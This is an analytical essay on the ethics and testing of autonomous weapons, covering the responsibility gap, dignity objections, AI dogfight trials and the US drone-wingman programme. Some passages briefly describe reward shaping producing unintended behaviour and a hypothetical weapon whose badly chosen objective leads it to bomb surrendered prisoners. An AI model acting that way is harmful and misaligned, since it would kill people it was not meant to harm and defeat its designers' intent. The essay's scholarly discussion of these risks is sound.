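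Later writers call the problem in step 3 a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow defends step 1 partly as a matter of respect. He writes that killing enemies when nobody accepts responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the culprits.

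Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, so step 2 contains the word "typically". Simpson and Müller (2015) give a peacetime example in *Just War and Robots' Killings*: a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge that engineers built to a sensible standard. The deaths are nobody's fault, and people go on building bridges. Sparrow's argument therefore works only if nobody is to blame for most of the deaths a weapon causes.

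An officer who orders a platoon to attack a town is responsible for that order, although the soldiers decide whom to shoot. An officer who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy column is likewise responsible when it does so, though Sparrow thinks the officer is not responsible even for lawful deaths if the machine really chose the targets. Responsibility is doubtful only when the aircraft does something the officer did not intend.

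### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow would blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. If they warned the buyer that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways the programmers could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

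Programmers deserve more blame than the comparison with parents implies. A company can decide whether its weapon keeps learning after delivery, whereas parents cannot stop their children growing up. The philosopher Wood (2026) defends some weapons that operate with a human out of the loop, but excludes those that learn in the field because people would lose control of them. Selling an armed aircraft that could learn to kill prisoners looks negligent in itself. Sparrow's point is stronger when software has stopped learning but is too complex to predict, since careful testers could still miss a fault.

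Armed forces usually hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but he thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander once a weapon truly chooses its targets, because the commander's orders would influence the choice without determining it.

Sparrow rules out blaming the machine because nobody can punish it. Its owners could lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but he does not count this as punishment unless the machine suffers. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would owe the machine compensation if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer this way would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers.

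Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear responsibility. Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and they hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool, such as a rifle or a car, to someone who isn't competent to use it. *Principles into Practice* uses a gentler comparison by the ethicist Deane Baker, who likens the user of an autonomous weapon to a dog owner.

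This reply works against the case Sparrow describes. An officer who knows that an aircraft might bomb prisoners out of revenge does wrong by launching it. If the officer does not know, someone who tested or approved the aircraft probably should have known. The reply does not cover a death that occurs even though everyone took proper care.

In a more realistic version of the bombed column, the aircraft fails to notice the surrender. The Harpy's seeker cannot detect a person with raised hands, and its commander knows that. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, treats recognising surrender as a problem of distinction. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks software might learn to do it, because surrender in law depends on visible acts. A soldier who wants to give up has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white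 flag. At night, however, a pilot or camera in a fast aircraft may be unable to see the flag.

### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons would cause some blameless deaths. They use "tolerance level" to mean the reliability that a system must achieve, given its value, its cost and who suffers if it fails. A weapon's level might allow it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. Governments would set the level, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who neglected their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody had, an unintended death could be nobody's fault, like the collapse of the bridge.

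The people who use the bridge benefit from it, but civilians in an enemy country did not ask for the weapon. Simpson and Müller therefore do not rely on the total number of deaths, because a policy can lower that total by putting a few people in greater danger. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which a population of 20 million faces some danger.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
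|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G helps some people more than others and makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, since the attacker's soldiers would escape danger and enemy civilians would face less danger than they do from human soldiers. They require that the risk to those civilians be both lower than an all-human force would impose and as low as technology allows.

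A test of accuracy would not be enough to show that a weapon met the first condition. A civilian's risk is roughly

r = n × p

where n is the number of attacks and p the chance that any one of them kills that civilian. If autonomous aircraft halved p but were so cheap that commanders launched three times as many attacks, the risk would rise by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons could make governments readier to go to war. Heller would require the state that wants to use the weapon to prove that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, one combat situation at a time.

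### Punishment and compensation

Even if an officer is morally to blame, a court may be unable to convict. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by their forces that they should have known about. A prosecutor might argue that an officer who knew the aircraft's documented capabilities should have known what it would do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this argument tempting but contrary to the leading authority, because a machine acting at high speed may give the commander no warning. The machine also cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could be liable.

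A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, including the officer who authorised the flight. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons, much as civil law makes companies pay for some accidents. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The manufacturer may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug.

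Compensation meets some of Sparrow's concerns. By paying it, the state acknowledges the victims and gains a financial reason to buy safer weapons. But compensation does little to deter an individual officer, and families may receive money without learning why their relatives died. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state could satisfy the international rules while disclosing nothing at home. The state would come closer to what Sparrow wants if it also published its investigation.

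Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who would permit an autonomous weapon only if a person accepted such responsibility beforehand. Blaming a volunteer is less unfair because the person agreed to it. A general who accepted responsibility would also have a strong reason to demand good test results.

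The arrangement would fail if the volunteer were too junior to refuse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when a wider system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. For that reason, only someone with the power to ground the aircraft should be able to sign.

### Accuracy and command responsibility

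Trsek thinks command responsibility has a limited purpose. Punishing a commander deters others and reaffirms the rules, but it does not bring back the dead. He argues that armed forces need it because target discrimination, the ability to tell lawful targets from others, is never perfect. If it were, there would be no failures to punish, so the more accurate a weapon becomes, the less command responsibility is needed.

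That is true of mistakes but not of crimes, for which commanders would still need to fear punishment. An aircraft that recognised every target perfectly would still bomb a column of prisoners if its commander ordered it to and its software did not prevent it. Even a perfectly accurate attack on a lawful target may do disproportionate harm to civilians.

Trsek is more convincing about who should answer for a mistake. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on electronic identification, and Trsek considers it absurd to hold the pilot liable for errors that human senses could not have caught. Trsek would instead hold responsible the person who sets the thresholds, and there is still such a person when the aircraft has no pilot.

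Having a pilot or captain to blame has not always led to punishment. Trsek recounts that after the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the pilot who misidentified the helicopters received immunity in exchange for testimony. His wingman faced 26 counts of negligent homicide, but neither man suffered more than administrative action. The captain of the Vincennes never faced charges and received several medals. Sparrow could reply that his condition requires only that someone *can* be held responsible. Still, if software replaces a pilot, the victims of honest mistakes may lose less justice than his argument implies.

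These cases fit the view of Bo (2025), who expects such errors to come from a series of linked human and machine faults. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she calls for accountability for the whole system. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That is plausible for much of the problem, because an air force can record who set the thresholds, who approved the software and which known faults they accepted. If it keeps no such records, it is responsible for the resulting gap.

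The older argument persists in military writing. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, cite an old IBM training manual's statement that "a computer can never be held accountable". That is correct, but it rules out only the machine, one of Sparrow's three candidates for blame.

### Being killed by a machine

Some critics believe that an attack by a machine violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if the aircraft killed only lawful targets and a general answered for every death. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to people should be aimed at them as subjects. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) developed this into the objection that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, whom Heller quotes, stress that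 machines have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death.

More accurate software would not answer this objection, but the objection also applies to weapons most people accept. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees its victims, and a shell cannot respect them. A reply to Sparrow, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. Any respect in an artillery attack must come from the people who decide to fire and take care over the decision. A commander sending an autonomous aircraft against a tank column can take the same care.

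One remaining difference is that the commander may not know that a particular tank exists, whereas an artillery officer has usually chosen the place to hit. But if dignity requires a person to consider each victim, it also forbids shelling a wood where troops may be hiding. The dignity objection is more persuasive when software picks out individual people by their appearance or behaviour, because perhaps no one has considered the victim at all.

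Simpson and Müller also predict that people will get used to the weapons, as they did to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts, and will stop seeing them as disrespectful. This reply is weak because people can get used to a practice that is still wrong. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before many states agreed in 1997 to give them up.

Heller replies that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, rejecting it for the sake of dignity leaves more civilians dead. Defenders of the objection can answer that death counts do not settle questions of rights. But civilians have rights too, and their claim not to be killed is stronger than a soldier's claim to be killed by a person rather than a machine.

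### Fear, anger and the military profession

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", software that would apply the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement before a weapon could fire. He did not expect perfection, but was convinced that machines "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". He relied partly on a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq. *The Decline of the Military Ethos and Profession of Arms* (Contratto, 2011) gives the results. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low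 levels.

The survey links anger to abuse by ground troops, but it is weak evidence about pilots. In the cases above, the crews who shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner had misidentified them, and there is little sign that they acted in anger. Fear matters more than anger in the air, and the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado fired in self-defence. An unmanned aircraft could wait for better evidence before firing, since nobody aboard would die if it were shot down. Commanders would have to accept losing some aircraft this way, and might not if they had few to spare.

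A machine without anger might still have bombed Sparrow's column. Arkin's machine could not seek revenge, but software with a badly chosen objective might calculate that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. To spare them, it would need a firm rule against attacking people who had surrendered and sensors that could recognise them. Arkin's governor might supply the rule but not the sensors.

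In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, first published in 2023, Deptula (2024) argues that such weapons can improve ethical conduct in war. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, expects recognition software to misidentify fewer targets than people do because hunger, stress and lack of sleep do not affect it. Unmanned aircraft can also usually stay over a target longer and gather more evidence. He describes commanding the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. When Iraqi forces placed weapons near protected sites, he ordered the weapons struck with inert bombs, which contained no explosive and so endangered less of what was nearby.

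The Iraqi example shows the value of accurate weapons, but the idea of using inert bombs came from a commander. Deptula gives no error rates for recognition software. He argues that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they can select targets, but this does not follow, since a weapon can select the wrong ones.

Contratto, an Air Force test pilot, is willing to assume that machines will one day apply the law as well as people do. He also thinks lawyers could divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the programmers and the commander. But he would still require a human in the loop for every offensive attack. He argues that deciding whether to kill is the military profession's gravest duty, and that officers who hand it to machines will lose their moral courage and drift into "ethical laziness". He exempts defensive weapons such as the Patriot, citing the right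 of self-defence.

If machines killed fewer civilians, preserving officers' character would be a poor reason to reject them. Contratto's argument about competence is stronger. Trsek's scheme depends on commanders who can set sensible thresholds, and officers learn to do that partly by making such decisions themselves. The Army's rote training gave Patriot crews little practice in doubting their system.

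However, keeping a human in the loop may not preserve this skill. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload it onto. A commander who carefully chooses an autonomous weapon's targets, area and time is extending their will, while an officer who approves a computer's recommendations one after another may be offloading it. Sparrow raised a similar concern in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on software to label aircraft as friend or foe. Contratto's rule would protect the profession only if officers had enough time and information to disagree with the machine's recommendations.

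### When the target has no crew

Several of these objections do not apply when the target is an unmanned aircraft or a missile, which has no dignity to violate, cannot surrender, and raises no question of mercy. Wood considers automatic anti-missile systems unobjectionable. Simpson and Müller count air-to-air combat among the clearest cases in which autonomous weapons could meet the conditions they set, because civilians are rarely present or are easy to identify. Heller expects machines to outperform people in the air and at sea before they do in cities.

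Ordering a fighter to attack only unmanned aircraft would not remove responsibility for mistakes. In 2003, Patriot units trying to shoot down missiles killed three airmen. The fighter would have to distinguish unmanned aircraft from crewed ones, and wreckage from the aircraft it shot down could fall on people below. If someone died, investigators would have to ask what error rate the commander had accepted and how many other aircraft were likely to be nearby.

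Contratto also warns that an autonomous weapon could bring a country to the edge of war without killing anyone. It could follow all its rules and still attack something without political leaders' knowledge, for example by shooting down another state's unmanned aircraft during a crisis. Leaders would have to decide before take-off whether to allow such an attack.

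## A fighter without a pilot and the AI dogfight tests

A dogfight is combat between aircraft whose pilots are close enough to see each other. Pilots learn its manoeuvres early because more complicated missions build on them. Dogfighting also suits programmers because it is mostly geometry and the result is easy to score. In 2020, software won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced pilot. Three years later, software flew a real F-16 against a crewed one. In both tests, people had already decided which aircraft was the enemy.

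### Byrnes's case for a pilotless fighter

In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014) predicted that machines would "inevitably outfly human pilots". Byrnes was a US Air Force captain who had flown Predator and Reaper drones, according to The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter jets out of the sky*. His argument started from the OODA loop, American fighter pilot John Boyd's account of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple stimulus, and Byrnes argued that a computer could make millions of corrections in that time.

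Byrnes imagined a small, stealthy fighter called the FQ-X, which could turn harder than any aircraft with a person inside. It would close to gun range and fire an explosive round into the enemy's engine. Two cannon rounds cost about $20, compared with roughly $300,000 for an AIM-9X missile. He thought that one FQ-X with a few hundred rounds could destroy an entire fleet. Its software would keep its skills while the aircraft sat in storage, and whatever it learned from being shot down could be shared with every other aircraft.

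Byrnes's main evidence was a 2008 experiment by a former F-15 pilot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which a program learned to manoeuvre into a firing position without examples of good tactics. It took place in a flight laboratory, and the flight path that Byrnes reproduces is only a few metres across. He also cited Google's work on image search and OpenCV, a free software library, as evidence that software could identify targets, but neither showed that it could do so in combat.

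Byrnes wanted people to keep some role. He suggested dividing an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, with a different level of autonomy for each stage. The aircraft would stay silent for most of the fight and contact its operator when a moral question outweighed the risk of transmitting. Alternatively, it could fire freely at unmanned aircraft but need consent to kill a person. Both schemes need a link to the operator, which an enemy may jam.

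### The replies

Major Michael Kreuzer, an Air Force intelligence officer, replied in the same journal in 2015 with *Examining Future Of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles And Remotely Piloted Aircraft*. He agreed that basic air combat is largely algorithmic, but objected that the MIT program only carried out calculations for specific scenarios. Its designers' assumptions limited what it could consider, he argued, while a pilot can use information that no programmer expected to matter. He also observed that since the 1940s, people had repeatedly predicted that human-level AI was about a generation away.

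Kreuzer was right that the MIT experiment could not support such a large forecast. But he underestimated the pace of progress, since software that had developed its own tactics beat an experienced pilot five years after his reply.

His other objections did not depend on the technology. He expected unmanned fighters to be somewhat cheaper than crewed ones, but not many times cheaper. He also thought governments would want an officer to answer for each use of force. He would accept offensive air-to-air missions under human control because he thought enemies were relatively easy to identify in the air early in a major war. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are a reason to doubt that.

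In *Future Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles (UCAV) And The Ethics Of Responsibility*, Sandner agreed with Byrnes that air-to-air combat would become unmanned. He worried that a jammed aircraft might fail to tell enemies, friends and civilians apart, though he acknowledged that jamming and spoofing can mislead pilots too.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials to find out whether software could learn close air combat. It chose eight teams, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. DeMay, White and colleagues ran the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). The teams began work in September 2019 and competed in the final event in August 2020.

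Each fight was between two simulated F-16s and lasted at most 300 seconds. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, set out the scoring. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a 2-degree cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

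D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. It was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The simulator did not model individual bullets. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, or if it flew below 1,000 feet.

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Heron's software then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The software won all five fights, which began from neutral positions. In most of them, it hit Banger's aircraft as the two first flew towards each other. Lockheed Martin's software also beat a graduate of the course 5 to 0.

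Fast reactions matter in such attacks. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover 1,760 feet per second, so they spend about 1.4 seconds between 3,000 and 500 feet apart. A pilot who takes a quarter of a second to react loses nearly a fifth of that time. The same delay would hardly matter to a pilot firing a missile from 30 miles away, so Byrnes's argument about speed is strongest for gun fights. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the teams, notes that fighter pilots do not typically use head-on shots or train in virtual reality.

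At every step, the simulator also gave the software its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. Browne, Harp and colleagues write in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025) that the pilot had no such advantage. DeMay and colleagues say they designed the headset to give the pilot matching information, and its display did show the opponent's range and closing speed. But Banger had to read and interpret that display, while the software could use exact values 50 times a second. In a real fight, both would have to work from imperfect sensors.

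Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. Software with a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that Heron's software was better than Banger in this simulator, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better.

### How reinforcement learning trains a pilot

Lockheed Martin trained its software by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. At each step, the software receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action, in this case a setting for the throttle and flight controls. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, the reward. Over many fights, training adjusts the policy, the rule for choosing actions in each state, so that total reward rises. Pope and colleagues' software looked for the policy π that maximised

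E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ( r<sub>t</sub> + α H(π(·|s<sub>t</sub>)) ) ]

Here E is the average over possible fights, r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, H measures how varied the policy's actions are in state s<sub>t</sub>, and α sets how much that variety counts. Without the H term, training might settle on mediocre tactics before the software tries better ones.

Untrained software flying at random would hardly ever get its opponent into a 2-degree cone, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Lockheed Martin's engineers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, such as gaining a good position behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that this technique, called reward shaping, tends to encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. To train their own practice opponents, they started the software on easier tasks and made the tasks harder as it improved.

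The software also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against stored copies of its earlier versions, and when it wins often enough, its current version is added to the collection. This method doesn't need demonstrations from pilots, and the simulator runs much faster than real time.

The resulting skill can depend heavily on the opponent. One version of Lockheed Martin's software, which the company did not enter in the final, won 58 and lost 15 of 100 fights against an earlier version. Against a simpler program that took cautious shots, it won only 38 and lost 26. The remaining fights were draws. Browne and colleagues give a more extreme example from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, lost more than 97 per cent of its games to opponents who used strategies designed to exploit its weaknesses. An enemy air force would look for similar weaknesses in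 a robotic fighter.

Moving the software into a real aircraft causes further problems. Real sensor readings arrive late and contain errors, and the engine and controls respond a little differently from the simulator's model. A small difference early in a turn can put the aircraft in a position that was rare in training. The software may then choose a poor action, which takes the aircraft further from familiar situations. The software may also have learned a tactic that works only in the simulator. One remedy is to vary the simulated aircraft and add sensor errors during training, so that the software does not rely on exact values. Pope and colleagues listed this as future work.

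### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software, with pilots aboard who can take over. AI software first flew it over several days in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights between then and September 2023. TweakReviews quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, as saying that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

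The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the tests and reprogrammed the software almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. This was a sensible way to do research, but the 21 flights did not all test the same version of the software, so nobody could use them to calculate how often the final version would fail.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. TweakReviews reports that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take control during the dogfights. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won, according to The Washington Times (2024).

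FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the software followed all the training rules, and describes its operation as safe and ethical. These rules keep pilots safe in practice fights. The simulator software of 2020 had not learned them, so following them at such speeds was progress. However, the rules do not cover when a pilot may lawfully shoot down another aircraft.

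Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and said that the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. The Air Force's press release said that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight. Browne and colleagues found that this was untrue, and the Air Force corrected the release after they asked about it. The AI flew only parts of each flight and could not take off, set up the dogfight or land. It also needed a continuous feed of high-quality data from the other aircraft. Engineers could add automatic take-off and landing fairly easily, but an enemy aircraft would not transmit its position to the AI.

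### The Gripen E and later flights

Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing dealt with part of this problem in 2025. Saab announced in June that Helsing's Centaur software had flown a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot aboard. In simulated combat beyond visual range, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Testers varied the starting distance, speed and heading, and switched off the data from command and control.

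Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors, so the test was more realistic than a fight in which the opponent reports its own position. It also covered the long-range combat that AlphaDogfight left out. But the testers had supplied the opponent, and the pilot still decided whether to fire. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a real weapon used this way would be semi-autonomous if the pilot had selected the target.

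Other recent tests have focused on teamwork and interchangeable software. In December 2025 the US Navy demonstrated coordination between several autonomous systems over a test range in California, according to ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). Two months later, the unmanned fighter Fury performed the same tasks with two companies' software in turn during a single flight, as Aerospace America reported. Unmanned fighters have also begun to fire live missiles at target drones. These are useful steps towards a working aircraft, but they do not test whether software can distinguish an enemy from a bystander.

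### Manoeuvring and choosing a target

The software in AlphaDogfight faced one other aircraft and was always rewarded for damaging it, so attacking was never a mistake. Software trained this way learns how to get into a firing position, but the training doesn't teach it when to hold fire. Over a real battlefield, the other aircraft might be an ally with a broken transponder or an airliner off its route, and skill at outflying it would make a mistaken attack more likely to succeed.

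Engineers could train software to make this choice as well. They might add friendly and civilian aircraft to the simulator and give a reward of 1 for shooting down an enemy, a penalty of c for shooting down anyone else, and nothing for holding fire. If p is the probability that an aircraft is hostile, firing is worthwhile on average when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 9, the software should fire when its estimated probability that the target is an enemy is above 90 per cent. With a penalty of 999, the estimate must be above 99.9 per cent. Someone has to choose the penalty, c, and so decide how many missed enemies are as bad as one airliner shot down. Guetlein wanted commanders to make that judgement for each mission by setting thresholds. If programmers fix the penalty during training, they make the judgement for every later mission. The example is simpler than war,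 where holding fire may lead to the loss of the aircraft or the people it is protecting.

The rule works only if the software estimates p correctly. An estimate learned in a simulator with few airliners may be far too high over a busy air route. Real examples are scarce. When Browne and colleagues wrote, the last two documented American victories over crewed fighters were from 1999 and 2017. They add that pilots' displays sometimes show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none, and that experienced pilots learn to notice when a display must be wrong.

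An enemy can also create false evidence. In one experiment that Browne and colleagues describe, small stickers made image-recognition software identify a stop sign as a speed limit sign with more than 90 per cent confidence. In another, changes too small for a person to see made software misclassify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 per cent of the time. Neither experiment involved a fighter's sensors, so the figures do not carry over to air combat. But the experiments show that software can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, which is dangerous if high confidence is all it needs to fire.

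Browne and colleagues go too far when they call these problems "closer to insurmountable barriers" than technical hurdles. They rely on a comparison with self-driving cars, and write that companies such as Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully. By then Waymo was carrying paying passengers in cars with no driver. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Beyond the Buzzwords* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry and urges the service to use commercial advances in AI. Browne and colleagues also claim that the most advanced algorithms can only "regurgitate training data in complex ways", but according to GTRI, Heron's software learned its unusual head-on attacks by itself. Their practical advice is sounder. They want the Air Force to keep such aircraft in development until the aircraft have coped with poor information and a deceptive enemy in realistic tests.

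Skilful flying could help with identification, because an unmanned fighter that can survive at close range could fly up to an unknown aircraft and look at it before firing, without risking a pilot. Looking is not always enough. In 1994, American pilots flew past two friendly Black Hawk helicopters and still mistook them for enemy aircraft and shot them down. Against an enemy with long-range missiles, an aircraft that came close to look might also be shot down before it could fire.

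### How far the forecast has held

Byrnes gave no date for his forecast and wrote that the technology might be viable "next year or in 30 years". His prediction about flying has held up well. Software beat expert pilots in a simulator six years later, and within ten years the Secretary of the Air Force thought it was about even with an expert pilot in the air. Those flights used the X-62A, a converted F-16 with people aboard, so they did not test the small, hard-turning aircraft that Byrnes had in mind.

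Crewed fighters have not disappeared. Byrnes called the idea that unmanned aircraft would only support them a "potentially tragic underestimation", and asked why any country would want a new fighter with a pilot. The US Air Force paused work on one in July 2024, partly because of its cost and advances in autonomy, but revived it in March 2025. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) expects unmanned aircraft to have the supporting role that Byrnes rejected. The new unmanned aircraft also cost more to fight with than the FQ-X. The Royal Australian Air Force notes that an engine used in several of them costs about $1 million and their missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

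Lieutenant Colonel Michael Byrnes, apparently the same officer who wrote *Nightfall*, co-wrote *Ready, Fire, Aim* with three others. The article calls tactical autonomy unrealistic in the near term and does not mention *Nightfall*. Byrnes may have changed his mind about how soon machines can make sense of a battle, but not about how well they fly. The article does not dispute that software can win a dogfight when it receives the enemy's exact position.

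## The US Air Force's drone wingmen

Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force is buying unmanned fighters for the supporting role that Byrnes rejected. Pilots in crewed fighters will direct them. The Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every weapon release, which would keep a human in the loop. That promise means less if the pilot has no time to question a shot, and it is hard to keep if jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone.

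### Two aircraft, with software from other companies

General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury. The Y marks a prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44. Both prototypes had flown by the end of October 2025, according to Breaking Defense. The Vengeance can carry missiles in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature small, while the Fury carries its weapons under the wings. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, Rogoway (2026) expects both to fly "right at the leading edge of combat".

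The drones' main job will be to help crewed fighters defeat enemy aircraft. The War Zone has also reported a fit check of the Fury with air-to-ground munitions. Targets on the ground would be harder to identify than those in the air, because most battlefields have far more civilian trucks nearby than airliners overhead.

In February 2026 the Air Force expected to choose between the two designs later that year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Coming Soon*. But in June it gave production contracts to both companies. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that month that the goal was more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade. The Pentagon requested $996.5 million for the programme in fiscal year 2027 and a further $150 million for advance procurement, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

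The later targets are much larger. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) gives a goal of at least 500 drones by 2032, and *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that the service ultimately wants 1,000. The first aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade. To meet the 2032 goal, the Air Force would have to more than triple the fleet within two or three years, when few of its pilots will have much experience directing the drones.

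Two other companies, RTX (through its subsidiary Collins Aerospace) and Shield AI, have separate contracts to supply the autonomy software. The Air Force wants either aircraft to work with either product so that it can replace a supplier whose software performs badly.

It also makes testing harder, because two aircraft and two software products give four combinations. The F-22 will be the first fighter to control the drones, with the F-35 and the planned F-47 to follow, which raises the number of combinations to twelve. A good record with one combination is only partial evidence that another will perform well. If a drone attacked a friendly aircraft, investigators might have to decide whether the fault lay with the drone's maker, the supplier of its autonomy software, the system that delivered the target data or the pilot who approved the shot.

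### The tests of 2026

The Fury fired its first missile on 10 July, according to the caption to an official photograph, Healy's *Test phase* (2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and launched an AIM-120 AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range, over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, so there was nothing in the sky for the missile to hit.

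Before the live firing, testers flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The 412th Test Wing helped run the live firing.

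Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, told Breaking Defense that the company's Lattice software took in a target track and an operator assigned the Fury to it. So the testers supplied the target, and the Air Force says a person also decided on the release.

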